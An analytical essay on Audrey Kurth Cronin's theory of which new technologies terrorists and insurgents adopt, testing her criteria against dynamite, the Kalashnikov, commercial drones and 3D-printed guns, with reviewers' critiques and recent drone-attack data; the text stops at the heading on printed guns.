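# Audrey Kurth Cronin's criteria for which new technologies violent non-state actors adopt

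## The theory of lethal empowerment and its list of criteria

Lethal empowerment theory is the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's account of which new technologies are likely to become popular tools of political violence, and why. She set it out in *Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation Is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists* (Oxford University Press, published in November 2019 but dated 2020). The theory concerns violent non-state actors: terrorists, insurgents, militias, criminal groups and lone attackers. In the book's conclusion, Cronin lists about a dozen characteristics that make a new technology attractive to them, including being cheap, easy to use and possible to hide. She draws the list mainly from the histories of dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, and uses it to look ahead to drones, autonomous systems and AI.

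Cronin directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin To Lead Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology* lists earlier posts at American University, the National War College, the Congressional Research Service and the office of the US Secretary of Defense. The book's main question is "How and why do non-state actors innovate differently from state actors?" She explained where the question came from in *Roundtable XII-14*, in her reply to reviews of the book by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021). Most experts held that terrorists are conservative and stick to guns and bombs, and she wondered whether that would last. The good data on terrorism start around 1970, so she spent ten years collecting more, going back to the nineteenth century.

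### Open and closed revolutions

Cronin classifies periods of technological change by who has access to the new technologies. In a closed technological revolution, states or scientific elites restrict access. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) gives nuclear weapons, battleships, jet fighters and radar as examples. All were expensive, rare and hard to build, and governments protected them with secret programmes and security clearances. In an open technological revolution, the public can buy, use and alter emerging technologies and find new purposes for them. Cronin's earlier example is the late nineteenth century. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerine in a shed behind the family house before patenting dynamite, Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic, and the Wright brothers built their aeroplane in a home workshop. Cronin estimates that each invention cost under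 $1,000. She dates the present open revolution from 1993, when the US government deliberately opened its maturing information technologies to commercial development.

Each kind of period has its own word for how technologies spread. Nuclear weapons *proliferate*, reaching a few more owners at a time while governments try to keep count. Telegraphs, radios and cars *diffuse* through markets and imitation, and nobody tracks who has one. Cronin also replaces the term "dual-use", which covers only civilian and military users, with "multiuse". Her *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes four kinds of user: professionals, "prosumers" (her word for professional consumers), hobbyists and ordinary consumers.

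The idea of diffusion comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers studied how farmers, doctors and households adopt new things, and concluded that much depends on how an innovation looks to the people who might adopt it. They ask whether it is better than what they already have, whether it fits their habits, how complicated it is, whether they can try it first, and whether they can see it working for others. Cronin extends this idea to weapons by treating bombers and rebels as adopters too.

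Cronin takes the idea of disruptive innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. A disruptive product is cheaper and simpler than the leading ones and at first performs worse, but it reaches people whom the leading firms ignore and later displaces those firms. Christensen contrasted this with "sustaining" innovation, which gives existing customers more of what they already pay for. His "innovator's dilemma" is that a well-run firm, listening to its best customers, keeps making sustaining innovations until it is too late. In the chapter headings of the paperback edition of *Power to the People* (2022), Cronin calls the Kalashnikov "A Humble, Yet Disruptive Innovation", classes the US military's large drones as sustaining technologies, and describes today's militaries as facing the innovator's dilemma. The analogy is imperfect, because Christensen's newcomers eventually take over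 the market, while a terrorist group with a cheap weapon does not replace an army. Cronin's claim about such groups in the 2020 article is more modest. She writes that their tools are "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact".

### The argument in three steps

Stripped down, the theory makes three claims.

1. Open innovation puts capable tools into very many hands, and no government decides whose.
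2. Some of these tools let individuals and small groups do three things that once took an army: draw people into violence (mobilisation), strike at a distance (reach) and coordinate complex systems (systems integration).
3. Violent non-state actors will tend to take up the tools that have certain characteristics. These characteristics are the criteria.

The Islamic State's recruitment through social media is a well-known example of mobilisation. Cronin defines reach broadly, as "the ability to attack, to defend, or influence through the use of violence" (quoted in Stiles, 2023, *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*). The retired US Marine officer T. X. Hammes (2020) describes a good example of systems integration in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. He recalls that during the American raid in Mogadishu in October 1993, Somali clansmen used handheld radios, mobile phones and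 runners to gather whole neighbourhoods against US special forces. Their equipment was no better than the Americans', but it gave them a command network that they had lacked and that the American commanders had not expected.

Only the third claim can be used to predict which products now on sale will matter. The first is also less essential than the book's subtitle suggests, because Stiles notes that Cronin classes the development of the Kalashnikov, one of her two main cases and at first a Soviet military secret, as closed. A tool can reach many hands through open innovation, but also through mass production by states that then sell it or give it away.

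### What is on the list

Accounts of the book give different versions of the list. Only the physicist Ruth Howes, in a review for the American Physical Society, quotes it directly at any length. In her version the technology must be "accessible; simple to use; transportable; concealable; effective; multiuse". It is also, "almost by definition", bought off the shelf, not cutting edge, symbolically resonant, given to unexpected uses and part of a cluster of new technologies that strengthen one another. Her version does not include the word "cheap", which appears in Hammes's version, in Matthew Ormsbee's review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *Power to the People*, and in *The Technology of Terror*, an essay by the terrorism researcher Christina Schori Liang. Schori Liang follows Hammes's phrasing closely enough that the two may not be independent sources.

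| Who restates the list | "Cheap" | "Effective" | "Not cutting edge" | What the list is said to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howes, for APS | no | yes | yes | qualities a technology "must have" |
| Hammes | yes | yes | no | what non-state actors "seek" |
| Ormsbee, in Strategic Studies Quarterly | yes | no | yes | what defines a "disruptive" technology |
| Schori Liang | yes | yes | no | conditions under which groups "will" adopt it |

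"Cheap" almost certainly belongs on the list. Two more reviewers, the political scientists Deborah Avant and Jennifer Spindel, writing in Law and colleagues, also name low cost among Cronin's criteria, and a theory based on Christensen's work would almost have to include it. Howes most likely left the word out when copying. Including it makes twelve criteria.

None of these readers reports a threshold for any of the criteria, such as a price, a weight or a number of hours of training. The definitions therefore have to come from the ordinary meaning of the words and from Cronin's use of them elsewhere.

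A technology is *accessible* if people outside the state can get it by any route, which rules out a nuclear warhead. It is *cheap* if a small group, or one person on ordinary wages, can pay for it. Cronin mentions dynamite at 36 cents a pound in Oregon. A fighter jet would be too expensive. A technology is *simple to use* if a person can learn to operate it without special training and without understanding how it works, as most smartphone owners do with their phones. This rules out anything that needs a trained crew.

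*Transportable* means that one person or an ordinary vehicle can take the technology where the user wants it, which rules out heavy artillery. *Concealable* means that the user can keep it out of sight, or that it draws no attention, until the moment of use, which rules out a tank. *Effective* means that it reliably does enough harm, or gets enough attention, for the user's purpose. It does not have to meet an army's standard. The military found dynamite too shattering and unstable for long-range artillery, but this did not matter to the anarchists, who had no artillery.

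*Multiuse* means that many kinds of people use the technology for many purposes, so it has a large lawful market and owning it proves little about the owner's intentions. An anti-aircraft missile fails this criterion because it has one purpose and one kind of lawful customer. *Not cutting edge* means that the technology has been around for a while. Stiles reports from the book that violent groups lack the means to develop complex technology, so they buy, steal or adapt its second or third wave. A laboratory prototype fails this criterion. *Bought off the shelf* means that the finished product is on ordinary sale, which excludes anything that a workshop must build to order or a foreign sponsor must deliver.

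A technology is *part of a cluster* if it works together with other new technologies that magnify its effect. Dynamite qualifies because the undersea telegraph and the mass-market newspaper spread word of each "dynamiting" around the world. A device that gains nothing from any other new technology would fail, though it is hard to think of one now that so many people carry cameras. A technology is *symbolically resonant* if it has a meaning for an audience beyond its tactical use. The Kalashnikov, for example, appears on the flag of Mozambique. Spindel's example of a failure is the smartphone, because a terrorist who holds one up looks like billions of other people with smartphones. Finally, a technology is *given to unexpected uses* if people use it for purposes its makers did not have in mind, as the hijackers of September 2001 did with airliners. A technology that people only ever use as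 the manual describes fails this criterion.

### Overlaps, and what an analyst can know in advance

Some of the twelve criteria overlap. Anything sold off the shelf is accessible, but so is a rifle that can be stolen or smuggled. Off-the-shelf technologies are usually not cutting edge, though a new smartphone model may be the most advanced available on the day it goes on sale to everyone. Multiuse and unexpected uses are easy to confuse, but a multiuse technology already has many known purposes, while an unexpected use is one nobody had anticipated. A technology that scores well on all twelve criteria has therefore not passed twelve separate tests, and simply adding up the scores counts a product's mass-market status two or three times.

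A bigger difficulty for forecasting is that only some of the criteria, such as weight and size, are properties of the object itself. Anyone can check these, and the price, when a product comes out. Accessibility depends on the law and the market, and can differ between neighbouring countries. Whether a technology is cutting edge depends on the year, and its simplicity and effectiveness depend on who uses it and for what.

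Symbolic resonance depends on an audience and tends to come after adoption. The Kalashnikov had no symbolic meaning for the wider world while only Soviet soldiers carried it. Boyd Brown, another of the reviewers in Law and colleagues, points out that the picture newspapers printed in 1956 showed an insurgent in the Hungarian uprising holding one. It appeared on flags later. Nobody can list unexpected uses beforehand. An analyst can judge only whether a product lends itself to tinkering, which is a weaker but usable criterion.

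That leaves about eight criteria that someone could score for a new product without knowing its future: accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable, multiuse, not cutting edge and off the shelf. "Effective" can be scored only in part, since tests can show what a device does but not whether it will serve a group's political purpose. Scoring the rest risks circular reasoning. If an analyst decides that a weapon was effective and resonant because terrorists liked it, the list will fit every past case but be useless for forecasting.

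### Necessary, sufficient, or a checklist

The last column of the table contains four different theories. Howes's "must have" makes the criteria necessary for a technology to catch on. Schori Liang's "will be rapidly adopted" makes them sufficient, and Spindel's wording is similar. Hammes describes a preference, and Ormsbee gives a definition.

The cases that open Hammes's review are a problem for the view that a technology must meet all of Cronin's criteria to be adopted. Afghan fighters shot down Soviet helicopters with Stinger missiles in 1986, Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a cruise missile in 2006, and the Houthis of Yemen attacked an American warship in 2016, also with a cruise missile. These weapons came from closed government programmes and were not sold to the public. Cronin could fairly answer that her theory is about *popular* tools, and that guided missiles stayed rare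 because each group needed a state's backing. But that answer does not cover the Kalashnikov, which is very popular and, as Ormsbee says, has no purpose except violence. It is multiuse only if the word means something like Hammes's "useful in a wide range of contexts".

The claim that the criteria are sufficient for adoption is harder to defend, for a reason Cronin herself gives. Spindel reports her warning that technology is not strategy and does not imply any particular strategy. People must want to commit violence and think a given tool suits their cause before its price matters. A product could meet every criterion in a country where nobody wants to use it for violence.

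Cronin's own description of the theory's purpose is more cautious than either reading. Brown quotes her as saying that it helps in anticipating "which new technologies hold the greatest potential" to become popular tools of violence, which suggests a ranking. The list is best taken as a checklist without weights. Other things equal, the more criteria a technology meets, the more likely it is to be used for violence. This is reasonable, but it leaves analysts plenty of room to disagree. Two analysts could disagree about whether a device that is cheap and simple but impossible to hide passes, and no reviewer reports a rule that would settle the matter. The claim can be tested only by comparing the technologies that a group could have used at a given time. Those that meet more of the criteria should turn up in more of the violence.

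### Avant's objection

Avant, writing in Law and colleagues, objects that almost all the criteria describe useful technology just as well. Low cost, ease of use, many uses and portability also make a product good for inventors, campaigners and people fighting an epidemic. She includes even symbolic resonance. Her concern is regulation. Cronin argues that regulation need not stifle innovation, but Avant replies that saying so is not enough when the features a regulator would want to suppress are the same ones that make the technology beneficial.

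The same observation is a stronger objection when applied to prediction, though Avant does not use it that way. Thousands of consumer products are cheap, simple, portable and widely sold, but hardly any become weapons. Because nearly all of these products meet Cronin's criteria, the list cannot identify the few that will be used as weapons. The criteria draw on Rogers and Christensen, who were explaining why ordinary people adopt ordinary products, so they were bound to describe a successful product.

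Cronin's reply answers Avant's other points but does not address whether the criteria separate future weapons from other products on sale. Avant had asked why the book singles out dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin answers that it was never meant as "a randomized examination of all lethal technologies", that it studies two standouts, and that it does consider rival explosives and firearms that spread less. Avant had also said that the book neglects harm done by states and treats states as the natural keepers of order. Cronin answers that the book is about non-state actors rather than state behaviour, and that it records many abuses by governments anyway. This is a fair defence of the book's scope.

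Cronin could better reply that the overlap with useful technology is part of her explanation: dynamite was hard to control because railway and mining companies wanted it and manufacturers were making money from it. On this view, the list is meant to predict which of the technologies that can already do serious harm will spread, not to separate harmful technologies from harmless ones. Avant's point is then a much weaker objection to the theory, but it is still just as strong a warning to regulators.

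That defence depends mostly on the criterion "effective", which is one of those that are hard to judge in advance. Dynamite and the Kalashnikov were plainly effective. Ormsbee objects in Strategic Studies Quarterly that both were lethal from the start, and calls it "a significant leap" to reason from them to social media, 3D printers and civilian drones. Howes found the list the most valuable part of the book's conclusion and thought it applied very well to recent digital technology. She also thought that Cronin had not made a strong case that terrorists could carry out the attacks Cronin feared.

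## Dynamite and the Kalashnikov as test cases

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 to solve a transport problem. Miners and tunnellers already had a powerful explosive, the oily liquid nitroglycerin. According to *Dynamite* (Stubblefield, 2026), it sped up tunnelling by 50 to 75 percent on some projects, but a knock could set it off. In April 1866 freight inspectors in San Francisco forced open a leaking crate of it, and the blast killed 15 people. California seized private stocks and banned transport within the state, and several countries banned the liquid altogether. According to Invention & Technology, a magazine on the history of engineering, railways and steamship lines were refusing to carry it. Nobel turned the liquid into a solid that workers could carry and divide with far less risk, and his customers escaped the bans.

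The change from nitroglycerin to dynamite is a cleaner test of Cronin's criteria than anything in dynamite's later history. The two products had the same active ingredient, seller and buyers, and liquid nitroglycerin was at least as powerful. They differed in how safely people could move and handle them and, as a result, in whether people could legally have them. Anarchists made dynamite their favourite weapon rather than nitroglycerin, which is strong evidence that "transportable" and "accessible" matter.

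Political bombing was older than dynamite. In 1867 Irish republicans known as Fenians blew down some sixty yards of wall at Clerkenwell Prison in London while trying to free one of their leaders. They used too much gunpowder, as *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror* describes, and killed twelve people. Dynamite was more powerful than gunpowder for its size. In 1881 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") used it to kill Tsar Alexander II.

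### Scoring the two weapons

Cronin calls dynamite the first "widely accessible, commoditized, inexpensive, and highly portable high explosive" (quoted in Benda, 2025). Besides the 36 cents a pound that buyers paid in Oregon, Stubblefield cites a New York company manager who complained in 1903 about how freely shops sold dynamite and asked for a law to restrict buyers. Controlling Nobel's own factories would not have controlled the supply, because rivals copied his product so often that there were as many as 125 varieties (Brown, in Law and colleagues).

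The table below gives scores for dynamite around 1881 and for the Kalashnikov before and after the Soviet Union began to share it. The scores are subjective judgements.

| Criterion | Dynamite, about 1881 | Kalashnikov, 1950 | Kalashnikov, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | yes | no | yes |
| Cheap | yes | no market | yes, often free |
| Simple to use | yes, for anyone who had worked with it | yes | yes |
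| Transportable | yes | yes | yes |
| Concealable | yes | partly | partly |
| Effective | yes for bombs, no for artillery | yes | yes |
| Multiuse | yes | no | no |
| Not cutting edge | arguable, at 14 years old | no | yes |
| Off the shelf | yes | no | in some places |
| Part of a cluster | yes: telegraph, newspapers | no | yes: television news |
| Symbolically resonant | beginning to be | no | yes |
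| Given to unexpected uses | yes | no | hardly |

Dynamite scores so well on the criteria that its column alone cannot show which ones mattered. The two Kalashnikov columns are more useful because the rifle was as light, simple and deadly in 1950 as in 1970, but rebels could get it only at the later date. "Multiuse" and "given to unexpected uses" do not help explain its adoption, since rebels used it as an ordinary rifle.

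Symbolic resonance is harder to date. In December 1880, a few months before the tsar's death, the anarchist Carlo Cafiero declared in the newspaper *Le Révolté* that "everything is good for us which is not legality". *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* treats the declaration as foreshadowing the attacks and the movement's bond with dynamite. So for a small audience of militants, some of the symbolism came before most of the bombings, and more followed. Stubblefield mentions a French group that called itself Les Dynamitards and a European anarchist paper that rated a pound of dynamite above "a bushel of ballots". According to the magazine Overland, an 1892 pamphlet, *La Dynamite*, announced that dynamite had "become the tongue of the French".

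Ordinary newspapers carried news of the attacks much further than the anarchist press could. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) credits the telegraph and the steam-powered rotary press with bringing it to millions of readers. Hammes describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the recruits carried out more bombings. If that is right, resonance helped dynamite spread after the early attacks, though it cannot explain those attacks.

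### The bombing dataset

Cronin's main quantitative evidence on dynamite is geographical. Hammes writes that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles gives the distance as 200 miles and limits the claim to Europe. The book is based on two databases, one of political violence innovation and one of terrorist innovation, which Cronin compiled with graduate research assistants from George Mason University and American University. She posted her data on her website, and Law praises her for this and hopes other terrorism scholars will do the same.

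The finding may be weak evidence that access to explosives made and sold nearby shaped what bombers used, because the pattern might look much the same if they had cared nothing about factories. A circle with a 150-mile radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the whole of England, so a modest number of factories could put most of western Europe's cities within 150 miles of one.

Factories very probably also lay where people and labour conflict were concentrated. Their best customers were mines and railways, and mining districts saw some of the bitterest strikes of the period. Stubblefield cites striking miners in Germany who used dynamite to sabotage their employer's coal mine, and Harry Orchard, who killed 13 non-union miners at a train depot in Colorado and later killed a former governor of Idaho who had clashed with strikers. Such places had dynamite, people who knew how to use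 it and labour conflict, so distance from a factory cannot separate the effects of the three.

Neither Hammes nor Stiles mentions a comparison of where bombings happened with where people lived or where strikes took place. A fair test would be to measure what share of political stabbings and shootings also took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. If the share was about the same as for bombings, being near a factory explains little. A better test would be to follow individual towns and see whether bombings rose after a factory opened nearby.

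It is also unclear what Cronin's team counted. Hammes gives a total of 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934. Stubblefield gives 7,000 in New York City alone over thirty years around the turn of the century, most of them politically motivated. These cannot be counts of the same thing. The larger figure may include extortion and private feuds, or the team may have recorded only attacks it could tie to a known movement. If the team missed many bombings, those may have happened in different places from the ones it recorded. The wave's worldwide reach is more certain. Ormsbee, citing the book, reports that it reached 52 countries.

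### A secret rifle that governments gave away

Mikhail Kalashnikov, a tank driver in the Soviet army, designed his rifle for conscripts with little training. Ormsbee writes that it was shorter and lighter than comparable rifles, had interchangeable, machine-made parts, and that recruits could quickly learn to take it apart and put it back together. The army adopted it in 1948 according to Brown, or 1949 according to Stiles. Stalin believed that it gave Soviet forces an edge and kept it from his allies, even the North Koreans, whom Moscow armed for the Korean War.

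The secrecy ended in 1956, when the rifle appeared in the Hungarian uprising. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used it to win friends and to trade, since the rouble had no value abroad. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Yugoslavia reverse-engineered it and produced its own copy without Soviet help. Hammes writes that tens of thousands of rifles from these factories reached legal and illegal markets.

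This history is awkward for a book about open technological innovation, because a government first restricted access to the rifle and governments later allowed it to spread. Even Law, a sympathetic reader, loses track of this in the introduction to the roundtable, grouping the AK-47 with dynamite as a product of "open" revolutions.

Cronin can keep the Kalashnikov as a case by separating how people invent a weapon from how it spreads. The rifle was a product of closed innovation but spread widely afterwards. It still fits her criteria, because a rifle that a government gives away is accessible. The distinction does less to support the claim that open innovation is the source of the danger. An analyst who watched only what private inventors were selling would have missed the most popular rebel weapon of the century. Applying the criteria in 1950 would have correctly classed the rifle as inaccessible,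 and the analyst would then have had to foresee that Khrushchev's foreign policy would change that.

### Did the Kalashnikov help rebels win?

To show the rifle's effect, Cronin cites the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of armed conflicts. Rebels won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the rise, but writes, in a passage Brown quotes, that its growing availability "seems to be an important element".

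The two percentages do not fully support even this careful claim. The dividing line is in the wrong place, since the rifle did not leave Soviet hands in any number until after 1956, yet Vietnamese communists had already beaten France in Indochina by 1954. Much else changed around mid-century. The Second World War had exhausted the European empires, and several chose to leave their colonies rather than fight on. New states often had weak armies. Both superpowers backed rebels, and a sponsor that shipped rifles usually sent money, training and heavier weapons too, so it is hard to credit the rifles alone.

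Governments also bought Kalashnikovs, but Hammes reasonably answers that rebels usually choose when a fight starts, so a weapon that brings them level with soldiers at close range helps them more than it helps the soldiers. That could well be true of ambushes without determining who wins wars. The advantage has also shrunk, since Stiles reports from the book that better body armour and medical care now keep more soldiers alive. A proper test of Cronin's claim would compare rebels who had the rifle with rebels in the same decades who did not.

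### The weapons that did not catch on

In her reply in Law and colleagues, Cronin names guncotton, ballistite and gelignite as explosives that failed to spread among violent groups the way dynamite did. For firearms, she mainly compares the Kalashnikov with the American M-16. Kalashnikovs outnumber the M-16 family, the next most common, by five or ten to one. The weapons that spread less are a harder test of her criteria than dynamite and the Kalashnikov, because a useful list of criteria should show where each of them fell short.

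Nobel developed ballistite as a more controlled explosive, and Cronin credits it with making rapid-fire artillery possible. It suited artillerymen, who needed to push a shell out of a barrel. Bombers wanted the shattering force that had made dynamite unsuitable for artillery, so for them ballistite did not meet Cronin's criterion of being "effective".

The list also fits guncotton, an explosive made by treating cotton with acid, fairly well. Early factories often exploded, and guncotton got a bad reputation before chemists learned to make it stable. By then, mines were starting to use dynamite. Like nitroglycerin, guncotton fell short on simplicity and ordinary commercial access.

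Gelignite is the main difficulty for Cronin's criteria, because it is hard to name a practical criterion that dynamite met and gelignite failed. Gelignite was a commercial product for the same miners and quarrymen, and a popular account of Nobel's inventions on USGenNet, a genealogy site, describes it as better suited than pure dynamite to blasting rock. The most likely explanation is that dynamite came first and already had customers, imitations and songs of praise in the anarchist press. Saying that gelignite lacked symbolic resonance only restates the fact that dynamite was already famous. Gelignite is also a nitroglycerin mixture itself, so whether it "failed" depends partly on whether one counts it as a rival to dynamite or a variety of it.

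Two explanations account equally well for why the M-16 spread less widely than the Kalashnikov. The first is that the Kalashnikov was simpler and more forgiving. The ethicist George Lucas wrote in a review for *Science* that purists mocked its inaccuracy, but that it was cheap, light, easy for untrained troops to use and extremely durable (quoted in Simanaitis, *On Deadly Accessible Technology*). The second is that the Kalashnikov was easier to get and cheaper. Moscow let its allies build it and gave rifles away for political reasons, on a scale that Washington did not match with the M-16. If this explanation is right, a clumsier Soviet rifle might have spread nearly as far. The comparison cannot separate the effects of design and supply, but the eight years of Soviet secrecy suggest that good design was not enough by itself.

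### Two winners and no sample

Avant asks why the book discusses these two weapons and not others, a question that deserves more weight than she gives it in calling it "merely a quibble". Cronin replies that the book was never a random survey and that it does cover Colt revolvers, Remington and Winchester rifles and a range of machine guns, though none of these gets a chapter and the Kalashnikov gets two. She argues that no other firearm has had the Kalashnikov's impact, citing an estimate by the writer Larry Kahaner that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. Digging as deeply into the others, she writes, "would not tell us much about how technology diffuses to nonstate actors".

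This is a good answer for a history of two weapons but not for a theory meant to predict, because we can only learn how often the criteria mislead by studying the failures too. Suppose a hundred products meet the criteria and two become popular weapons. A researcher who studies only those two will find that both meet the criteria, but an analyst who warns about all hundred products will be wrong 98 times. Studying the two successes can suggest what a popular weapon needs, but it can't show how often a product that meets the criteria becomes one.

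Among Cronin's own examples from the late nineteenth century, dynamite, the radio and the aeroplane all came out of private tinkering at little cost, but only dynamite became a favourite of the anarchists. The aeroplane was neither cheap nor simple for a conspirator in 1910. Her near misses partly serve as a proper sample, but she chose them as rivals to the technologies that were adopted, so they help to explain why dynamite was adopted over gelignite but not why most cheap, portable inventions never hurt anyone.

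### How the dynamite wave ended

According to Hammes's account of the book, regulation reduced the bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Stiles adds that Cronin thought cooperation between European police and intelligence services was essential. Governments had moved slowly because industry wanted cheap explosives. The USGenNet account says that all governments had strict rules on making and transporting dynamite. This does not contradict the New York manager's complaint, which was about who could buy it.

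American authorities pursued anarchists more than explosives. After someone threw a bomb at police in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886, a court convicted eight people, and four were hanged on flimsy evidence, according to the Star Tribune's *America has lived through an 'age of terror' before*. Bombings continued. In September 1920 a man parked a horse-drawn wagon full of dynamite opposite the J. P. Morgan bank on Wall Street and walked away. The explosion killed 38 people according to Readex's *The Wall Street Bombing of 1920* (2018), 30 according to Hammes and 40 according to Stiles. Hammes writes that the American campaign stopped only when the country dealt with the social causes behind it.

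The contrast supports regulation, but less strongly than it seems to. Europe's police also cooperated and its politics changed, so nobody can say how much the new laws did alone. Grievances mattered on both continents. *No one is safe*, a chapter from Manchester University Press, traces the French attacks of the 1890s to unemployed young men who had suffered from recession and exploitation and read magazines that promoted dynamite.

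The end of the American bombing campaign is more revealing for Cronin's theory because dynamite remained plentiful. In 1923 the United States used 326 million pounds of it, according to a *Scientific American* article discussed in the newsletter *the blast factory* (2023). That is nearly three pounds per person. Dynamite was still portable, effective and mass-produced while the campaign was dying out. The criteria help explain why an American bomber in 1886 would choose dynamite, but not why so few Americans wanted to carry out bombings by 1934.

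## Small drones and 3D-printed guns: predictions and record

Cronin already knew the history of dynamite and the Kalashnikov when she chose them as examples. Small drones and 3D-printed weapons are a fairer test of her criteria, because much of their history was still to come in 2019. In her reply in Law and colleagues, she forecasts that terrorists will probably expand their use of small drones and 3D printing, along with robotics, facial recognition and autonomous systems. She gives no date or quantity, so almost any increase would fulfil the forecast.

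### What had already happened by 2019

In 2011 American authorities arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics student from Massachusetts, for plotting to fly model aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. When Brown raised the case in his review, Cronin agreed that armed drones were "not that new, after all".

The Islamic State then used shop-bought drones in a war. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) describes how the group scouted a Syrian air base with drones before capturing it in 2014. It later armed consumer quadcopters (small drones with four rotors). General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew within 24 hours, 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi effort "nearly came to a screeching halt" (quoted in Braun, *Miniature Menace*). Hammes writes of 70 missions rather than 70 drones,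 so some aircraft may have flown more than once.

Cronin's book came out in late 2019, so none of this counts as a prediction. Nobody yet knew whether many other groups would follow, whether armed drones would spread far beyond the Middle East, whether terrorists in peaceful countries would use them, or whether printed weapons would matter at all. Cronin took 3D printing seriously partly because of a University of Virginia project in which students printed a drone and steered it with an Android phone's navigation system. It took them about thirty hours and cost less than $2,500. She also described right-wing extremists and extreme libertarians sharing files for printable guns on encrypted platforms.

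### Scoring the quadcopter and the printed gun

The scores below are for 2019 and, as with dynamite and the Kalashnikov, they are subjective.

| Criterion | Commercial quadcopter | 3D-printed gun |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | yes, in ordinary shops | yes, for anyone with a printer and the files |
| Cheap | yes, a few hundred dollars | yes, apart from the printer |
| Simple to use | yes to fly, less so to arm | no, because the user must first make it |
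| Transportable | yes | yes |
| Concealable | yes on the ground, partly in the air | yes |
| Effective | yes in battle, unproven elsewhere | doubtful, because many were unreliable |
| Multiuse | yes | the printer yes, the gun no |
| Not cutting edge | yes | partly |
| Off the shelf | yes | the printer yes, the gun no |
| Part of a cluster | yes: phones, cameras, online video | yes: file sharing, encrypted messaging |
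| Symbolically resonant | partly | yes, for a small audience |
| Given to unexpected uses | yes | the printer yes, the gun hardly |

The quadcopter's most debatable score is for symbolic resonance. Spindel's doubt about smartphones also applies to small drones, which Walmart and Target sell. But for the Islamic State, the drone's propaganda value came more from its camera than from the aircraft itself. Paterson and Khalil write that aerial footage of attacks made the group's videos more cinematic and helped it recruit.

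Anyone using Cronin's list in 2019 would have correctly ranked the quadcopter above the printed gun. But the quadcopter's score for "effective" would have rested partly on the Islamic State's campaign, so 2013 is a better date for the test. At about that time, according to Chávez and Swed in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, rapid advances made commercial drones available to a broad range of militant groups. The quadcopter would already have scored well on nearly all the criteria that an analyst can check in advance, and within four years it was a serious weapon in Iraq. This counts in the list's favour, even if nobody published the score at the time.

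### Armed drones since 2020

Håvard Haugstvedt's *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024) has the longest record of armed drone attacks by violent non-state actors, with 1,122 between 2006 and 2023. Hezbollah carried out the first in 2006, and the next came only in 2014. Attacks peaked in 2017, almost entirely because the Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa, and reached a new high in 2023. According to International Policy Digest, 1,107 of the attacks took place between 2017 and 2023, about 158 a year.

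Up to 2023 the attacks were still concentrated in one region, with 91.3 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. Haugstvedt counted 27 incidents in Myanmar and 22 in Mexico, though he left out many Mexican cases that officials had reported without details he could verify.

Many more groups have since used drones. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence around the world, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. IT Brief New Zealand reports a count of 565 groups for 2018 to 2025. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* compares ACLED's five-year total of 469 with only 10 groups in the single year 2020, which exaggerates the growth.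 ACLED also found such groups flying drones in at least 17 countries in 2025. The large number of groups in so few countries suggests that many are small local militias, and that the count partly reflects how finely ACLED divides them.

Adoption can be fast within a single country, as it was in Colombia. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. By 2025 almost all the major armed groups in the country were thought to have armed drones.

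In West Africa the most active drone user is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. Early in 2026, Channel Africa's *Armed groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State are increasingly using drones* cited ACLED's count of at least 69 JNIM drone strikes since 2023. By mid-November the count was 187, according to the Reuters report *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Some of the difference may come from late additions to the data, but much of it is probably new attacks. In April 2026 JNIM and Tuareg-led separatists used drones in a joint assault on Mali's army and its Russian allies.

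The Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights mainly in Nigeria, is further behind. It has adopted armed drones but does not yet use them routinely. According to Solano's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), armed drones played a key role in four simultaneous ISWAP attacks on Nigerian forces in late October 2025. But ACLED recorded only 15 ISWAP attacks with armed drones from 2024 to November 2026.

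Terrorists in peaceful countries have achieved much less with drones. Paterson and Khalil list two American plots that the authorities stopped in 2024, a Belgian one in October 2025, and an Australian case a month later. In the Australian case, police arrested seven people and found explosives, homemade guns and a drone carrying a bomb. None of the recent Western plots on their list killed anyone with a drone. Cronin's forecast has come true mainly for insurgents, militias and cartels, who have territory to practise in and soldiers nearby to attack, rather than for the "tomorrow's terrorists" of her book's subtitle.

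### Printed guns

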